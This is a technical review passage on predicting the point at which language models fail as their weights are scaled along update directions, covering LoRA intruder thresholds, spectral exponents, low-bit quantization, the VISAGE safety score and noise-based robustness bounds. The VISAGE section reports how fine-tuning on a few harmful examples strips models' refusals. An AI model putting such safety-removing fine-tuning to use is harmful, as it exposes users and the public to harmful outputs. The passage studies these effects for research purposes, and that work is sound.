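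Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, predict the coefficient at which an intruder appears in each matrix:

α_intruder = θ̄/σ₁(δ_l)

The numerator θ̄ is the strength at which a single new direction stands out from the existing ones. To find it, let σᵢ be the singular values of W_l, c the ratio of the matrix's shorter side to its longer side, and z a number slightly above the largest σᵢ. Then

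φ(z) = average of z/(z² − σᵢ²)
θ̄ = 1/√(φ(z)[cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z])

For a large square matrix of random numbers, θ̄ is half the largest singular value. If the matrix's largest singular value is 4 and the update's is 1, the intruder should appear at α = 2.

Xie and Alanwar fixed their success criteria before testing the formula on 18 LoRA adapters. Its prediction came within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82% of the matrices, but assigning every matrix the median measured threshold of its adapter would have achieved 83%. Replacing θ̄ in the formula with the matrix's largest singular value lowered the formula's result to 71% but ranked the matrices slightly better, with a correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.66.

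More importantly, they scaled the adapters and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is a test along a linear path:

| Adapter | Median measured threshold | Perplexity at α = 1 | At α = 2 | At α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, math, rank 256 | 0.65 | 9.7 | 9,092 | Not stated |
| Mamba-2.8B, math | 1.00 | 9.8 | 14.2 | 2,478 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, math, rank 256 | 1.74 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |
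| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, rank 16 | 3.80 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

Models with lower thresholds failed earlier. Across 16 adapters, the coefficient at which perplexity reached 1.5 times its base value had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the median threshold. These thresholds come from scanning the matrices rather than from the formula, but neither method requires running the model.

Part of this correlation probably comes from the unit of α. If one adapter is twice as long as another in the same direction, its threshold and onset are both half as large. Across such adapters, the two values correlate perfectly just because the adapters differ in length.

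A separate experiment shows that the effect of a weight change depends on more than its length. Xie and Alanwar scaled up only the matrices past their predicted thresholds, then only the others, and gave both changes the same total norm. In Mistral-7B, the first change raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while the second raised it to 39. The difference was much smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where the two changes raised perplexity by 4.20 and 2.69.

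Treating each layer separately also had little practical benefit. Limiting the Mistral adapter's strength layer by layer reduced forgetting by 62%, but reducing its strength by the same factor in every layer worked about equally well.

Intruders can't explain every cliff. When Xie and Alanwar did ordinary full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest new direction was typically more than 100 times too weak to count as an intruder. Yet Gemma-3-12B's math score collapsed before the coefficient along its instruction-tuning direction reached 2. The comparison is loose because instruction tuning involves much more training than their runs, but broad changes can clearly break a model too.

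The measure also has a technical weakness. *VeFA* (2025) notes that individual singular vectors can swap places without any loss of knowledge, so it recommends comparing the whole space they span.

### Heavy tails and outlier weights

Another group of measures depends on the original matrix but not on δ. Heavy-tailed self-regularization theory fits a power law, x^(−ν), to the largest eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of W. A smaller ν means a few directions are much stronger than the rest. According to *SETOL* (2025), better models tend to have smaller exponents when ν is between 2 and 6, and ν = 2 is a critical value below which a layer has difficulty learning more. *ActTail* (2026) uses the exponents to choose how many activations to drop at each matrix, so they can provide some information about tolerance to damage.

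The exponent ν of a starting weight matrix is a poor predictor of an onset because it is the same whichever direction we move the matrix. Recomputing ν along the path might not help much either. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the pattern of exponents across layers can still be used to identify a model's base model after many kinds of fine-tuning.

The exponents aren't reliably linked to quality either. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compares ordinary transformers with ones that use a bounding function instead of normalization. In the comparison with the most parameters and data, 92.2% of the modified model's layers had exponents in the healthy range, compared with 63.6% of the ordinary model's, but the modified model's validation loss was 27.9% higher. *ActTail* acknowledges that the exponent also varies with the range of values used to fit it.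 *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) notes that the exponent doesn't determine how concentrated a finite matrix is.

The obvious measure for outlier weights is the relative change |αδ_j|/|w_j| of each critical weight w_j, because setting a single super weight to zero can ruin a model. Some quantization methods, including SpQR and OWQ, keep a small share of sensitive weights at higher precision for a similar reason. A large relative change at a known super weight would be a good reason to expect early failure, but a small change doesn't mean the model is safe. The critical weights are also hard to find, since Subramanian and colleagues found that size alone often fails to identify them.

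### Low-bit quantization

Quantization gives these measures a useful test because its quality can also fall suddenly. With b bits, each weight can take 2^b values. For simple rounding to evenly spaced values, the spacing grows quickly as the number of bits falls:

| Bits per weight | Values | Spacing as a share of the range | Squared error relative to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 6.7% | 1 |
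| 3 | 8 | 14.3% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 33.3% | 25 |

Going from 3 bits to 2 makes the typical error 2.3 times as large. Under random noise, Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell from 90% to 10% of its starting value as the noise grew by an even smaller factor. Removing one bit can therefore cross the whole transition, so a score drop between 3 and 2 bits doesn't show how sharp the transition is.

Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three models on 67 tasks that required using software tools, mostly with instructions in Polish. These are the shares of tasks they completed:

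| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 80.6% | 83.6% | 74.6% | 53.7% | 71.6% | 4.5% |
| Bielik-Minitron-7B | 44.8% | 46.3% | 52.2% | 50.7% | 46.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B | 19.4% | 17.9% | 10.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 1.5% |

All three models collapse at the same step but fail in different ways. At 2 bits, the 7B model's failed attempts had a median length of 9,139 tokens over four steps. The 11B model usually stopped much sooner. In 37 of its 64 failures, it answered at the first step without using a tool, and nearly all of these answers contained made-up results. Even a correct forecast of where a model breaks down may therefore not predict whether its answers will run too long or end too early.

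The apparent threshold also depended on the scoring. In an earlier version of the test, some correct answers had awkward decimals, and models that rounded an intermediate result failed. With that version, the drop seemed to occur between 4 and 3 bits. After Prejzner fixed the answers, it moved to between 3 and 2 bits.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* that 2-bit models fail for a different reason from 4-bit ones. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on factual recall. When the 4-bit model made a mistake, it often still ranked the right answer near the top, and inserting the original model's activations at the right place repaired many of its errors. Neither was true of the 2-bit model, and more than 30% of the gate inputs in its feed-forward blocks had changed sign.

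They also found that the 2-bit model's activation errors lined up with the main directions of the original activations, with a similarity of about 0.8, compared with 0.3 at 4 bits. They conclude that the errors directly interfere with the model's main features. But the alignment could be a result of the collapse. The error is the 2-bit model's activation minus the original one, so if the original signal disappears, the missing signal becomes a large part of the error and points in the same directions.

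Model size affects failure under quantization, as it does under random noise. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 2-bit models with fewer than 2 billion parameters failed on every kind of task. Models with at least 4 billion could keep some of their knowledge if the quantization used small groups of weights and enough calibration data, but their reasoning still collapsed.

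Versions of a model quantized to different bit widths don't lie on one line, because the rounding errors at 2 bits aren't a multiple of those at 3. Researchers could turn the comparison into a proper test by moving a full-precision model gradually toward its 2-bit version, which would show both the onset and the width of the failure.

### The VISAGE safety score

Peng and colleagues' VISAGE score summarizes how safe a model remains under random weight changes. Along their layer-scaled random directions, they vary α from −0.5 to 0.5 and measure S, the percentage of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse:

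VISAGE = average of (100 − S), over the models with S < 100

The result is averaged over three random directions. Because the formula leaves out points where the model refuses nothing, it measures the depth of the safety basin, not its width. Suppose one model refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and nothing beyond, while another refuses everything up to α = 0.4 and nothing beyond. Both score 100, although their onsets differ by a factor of four.

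Peng and colleagues say that the score measures the risk from fine-tuning. Their evidence comes from two models, which they fine-tuned on harmful examples and tested on 520 harmful requests:

| Model | VISAGE | Not refused before | After 10 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher score stayed slightly safer, but chance would give the right order half the time. The refusal rates before fine-tuning, which are easier to measure, gave the same order. Another table in the paper lists Vicuna's score as 77.37, so the score is uncertain by a few points.

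When Peng and colleagues mixed safe examples into the harmful ones, both models continued to refuse nearly all the requests. VISAGE can't predict this effect, because it is measured only on the model before fine-tuning. The score also depends heavily on the system prompt. For one version of Mistral-7B, removing the prompt lowered the score from 74.11 to 20.78 with no change to the weights.

### A guarantee from random noise

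Chen and colleagues use noise differently, to prove a limit on how much a weight change can harm a model. Let p be the model's average score when its weights have random noise with standard deviation σ. After a further change Δ, the average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The noisy copies of a model form a cloud around its weights. If Δ is short compared with σ, the clouds before and after the change overlap almost completely, so their average scores can't differ much. The bound covers the worst case, in which all the failing models lie on the side Δ points toward.

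With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28. A change of length 0.003 subtracts 1, which leaves 0.28, and Φ(0.28) is 61%. Longer changes leave much less:

| Length of Δ | Guaranteed average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.003 | 61% |
| 0.006 | 24% |
| 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.071 | Practically 0% |

The last row is the length of the ten-step fine-tuning on AdvBench, the shortest in Chen and colleagues' comparison. They list 0.01 as the guaranteed region, but these numbers provide almost no guarantee at that distance.

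Random noise with σ = 0.003 moves a 7-billion-weight model a distance of about 250, more than 80,000 times as far as the change that leaves a guarantee of 61%. The bound therefore covers a tiny part of the observed basin. It can still be correct, because it also has to hold in worst-case directions, where a very short move does break a model. But it can't predict the onset in an ordinary direction.

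Using more noise wouldn't solve this. To guarantee a score of 50% after the AdvBench fine-tuning, the model would need to keep p = 0.9 at σ = 0.055, but Qwen2.5-7B's coding score is zero at about a ninth of that noise. The guarantee also applies to the average of the noisy copies, so a developer relying on it would have to add noise to the fine-tuned model before using it.

### Training a model to tolerate noise

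Chen and colleagues also tried to widen the basin by training with noise. They trained another version of their small GPT-2 model, adding fresh noise with σ = 0.01 before computing each gradient and then applying the gradient to the weights without the noise. They compared it with a normally trained model before and after fine-tuning both on Alpaca:

| Measure | Normal training | Training with noise |
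|---|---|---|
| Loss on web text before fine-tuning | 2.94 | 2.97 |
| Loss on web text after fine-tuning | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| LAMBADA accuracy before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 32.9% |
| LAMBADA accuracy after fine-tuning | 26.8% | 28.3% |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Training with noise reduced the rise in loss from 0.55 to 0.40 but didn't prevent forgetting.

Chen and colleagues conclude that tolerance to noise directly translates into less forgetting. They also argue that random noise should do more damage than benign fine-tuning, since fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. Their comparison of several training methods contradicts both claims. These are losses on the original web text, with lengths calculated from the units in their table:

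| Training method | Unchanged | Random noise, length 225 | Fine-tuned on other web text, length 2.25 | Fine-tuned on code, length 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.05 | 3.68 | 7.13 | 7.00 |
| Continuous dropout, 0.1 | 3.06 | 3.25 | 8.89 | 9.71 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization, 1.0 | 3.08 | 3.32 | 4.47 | 3.66 |
| Weight noise | 3.11 | 3.19 | 4.55 | 3.71 |

Continuous dropout, which adds random variation to activations during training, made the model more tolerant of weight noise than normal training did, but that model forgot the most. In every row of the table, fine-tuning did more damage than random noise that moved the weights 100 times as far.

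Peng and colleagues note that training moves through a very small part of weight space and that a random direction is nearly at right angles to it. A test that adds random noise to the weights can therefore miss fragility in the direction that fine-tuning will take.

A noise test can mislead even when the noise has the right size and is added in the right place. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) compares real errors from quantizing activations with random noise of matched size. In Llama-3.2-3B, both gave the same perplexity, but the noise reduced accuracy on trivia questions 3.1 times as much as the real errors did.

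A better noise test would keep the singular values of each matrix in a task vector but replace its singular directions with random ones. If the model fails at the same distance along the altered vector as along the real one, then the size and concentration of the change explain the onset. If it fails much earlier along the real vector, the particular directions learned in training must matter.

### A fair test of prediction

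A fair test would need many directions of several kinds, such as random noise, LoRA adapters, full task vectors, lines between checkpoints and near-worst-case directions. At each α, the model would answer the same prompts with the same decoding settings and length limit. Researchers would separately record the α at which answers first fail to end, special tokens first appear in the visible text, and the text first becomes incoherent. Some paths may never show one of these failures, and researchers should record that instead of dropping those paths.

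The researchers would also have to choose the formulas before seeing any onsets. These would be reasonable candidates, with a constant C for each one fitted on a separate set of directions:

| Predictor | Predicted onset |
|---|---|
| Length alone | C/‖δ‖ |
| Relative change | C/√(Σ‖δ_l‖²/‖W_l‖²) |
| Largest singular value | C/(largest σ₁(δ_l)/σ₁(W_l) in any layer) |
| Intruder threshold | C × median of θ̄/σ₁(δ_l) |
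| Curvature | C/√(δᵀHδ) |
| Stop-token margin | Margin divided by how fast it falls near α = 0 |

The other predictors have to outperform a baseline that uses length alone. For a fair comparison, the researchers should convert each onset to a distance, α*‖δ‖, before calculating correlations. Otherwise, any formula that divides by the length of δ will seem predictive simply because longer vectors need smaller coefficients.

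They should also report results within each kind of direction. Any measure that separates random noise from worst-case directions would have a high overall correlation, even if it couldn't predict which of two LoRA adapters fails first. Testing a formula on models not used to fit its constants would show whether it works more generally.

No published study seems to have done this. Xie and Alanwar came closest, since they fixed their main criteria beforehand, followed lines in several model families and compared changes of equal norm. But they scaled only LoRA adapters and located the onset by perplexity, so their results don't show when a model stops ending its answers, leaks special tokens or becomes incoherent.
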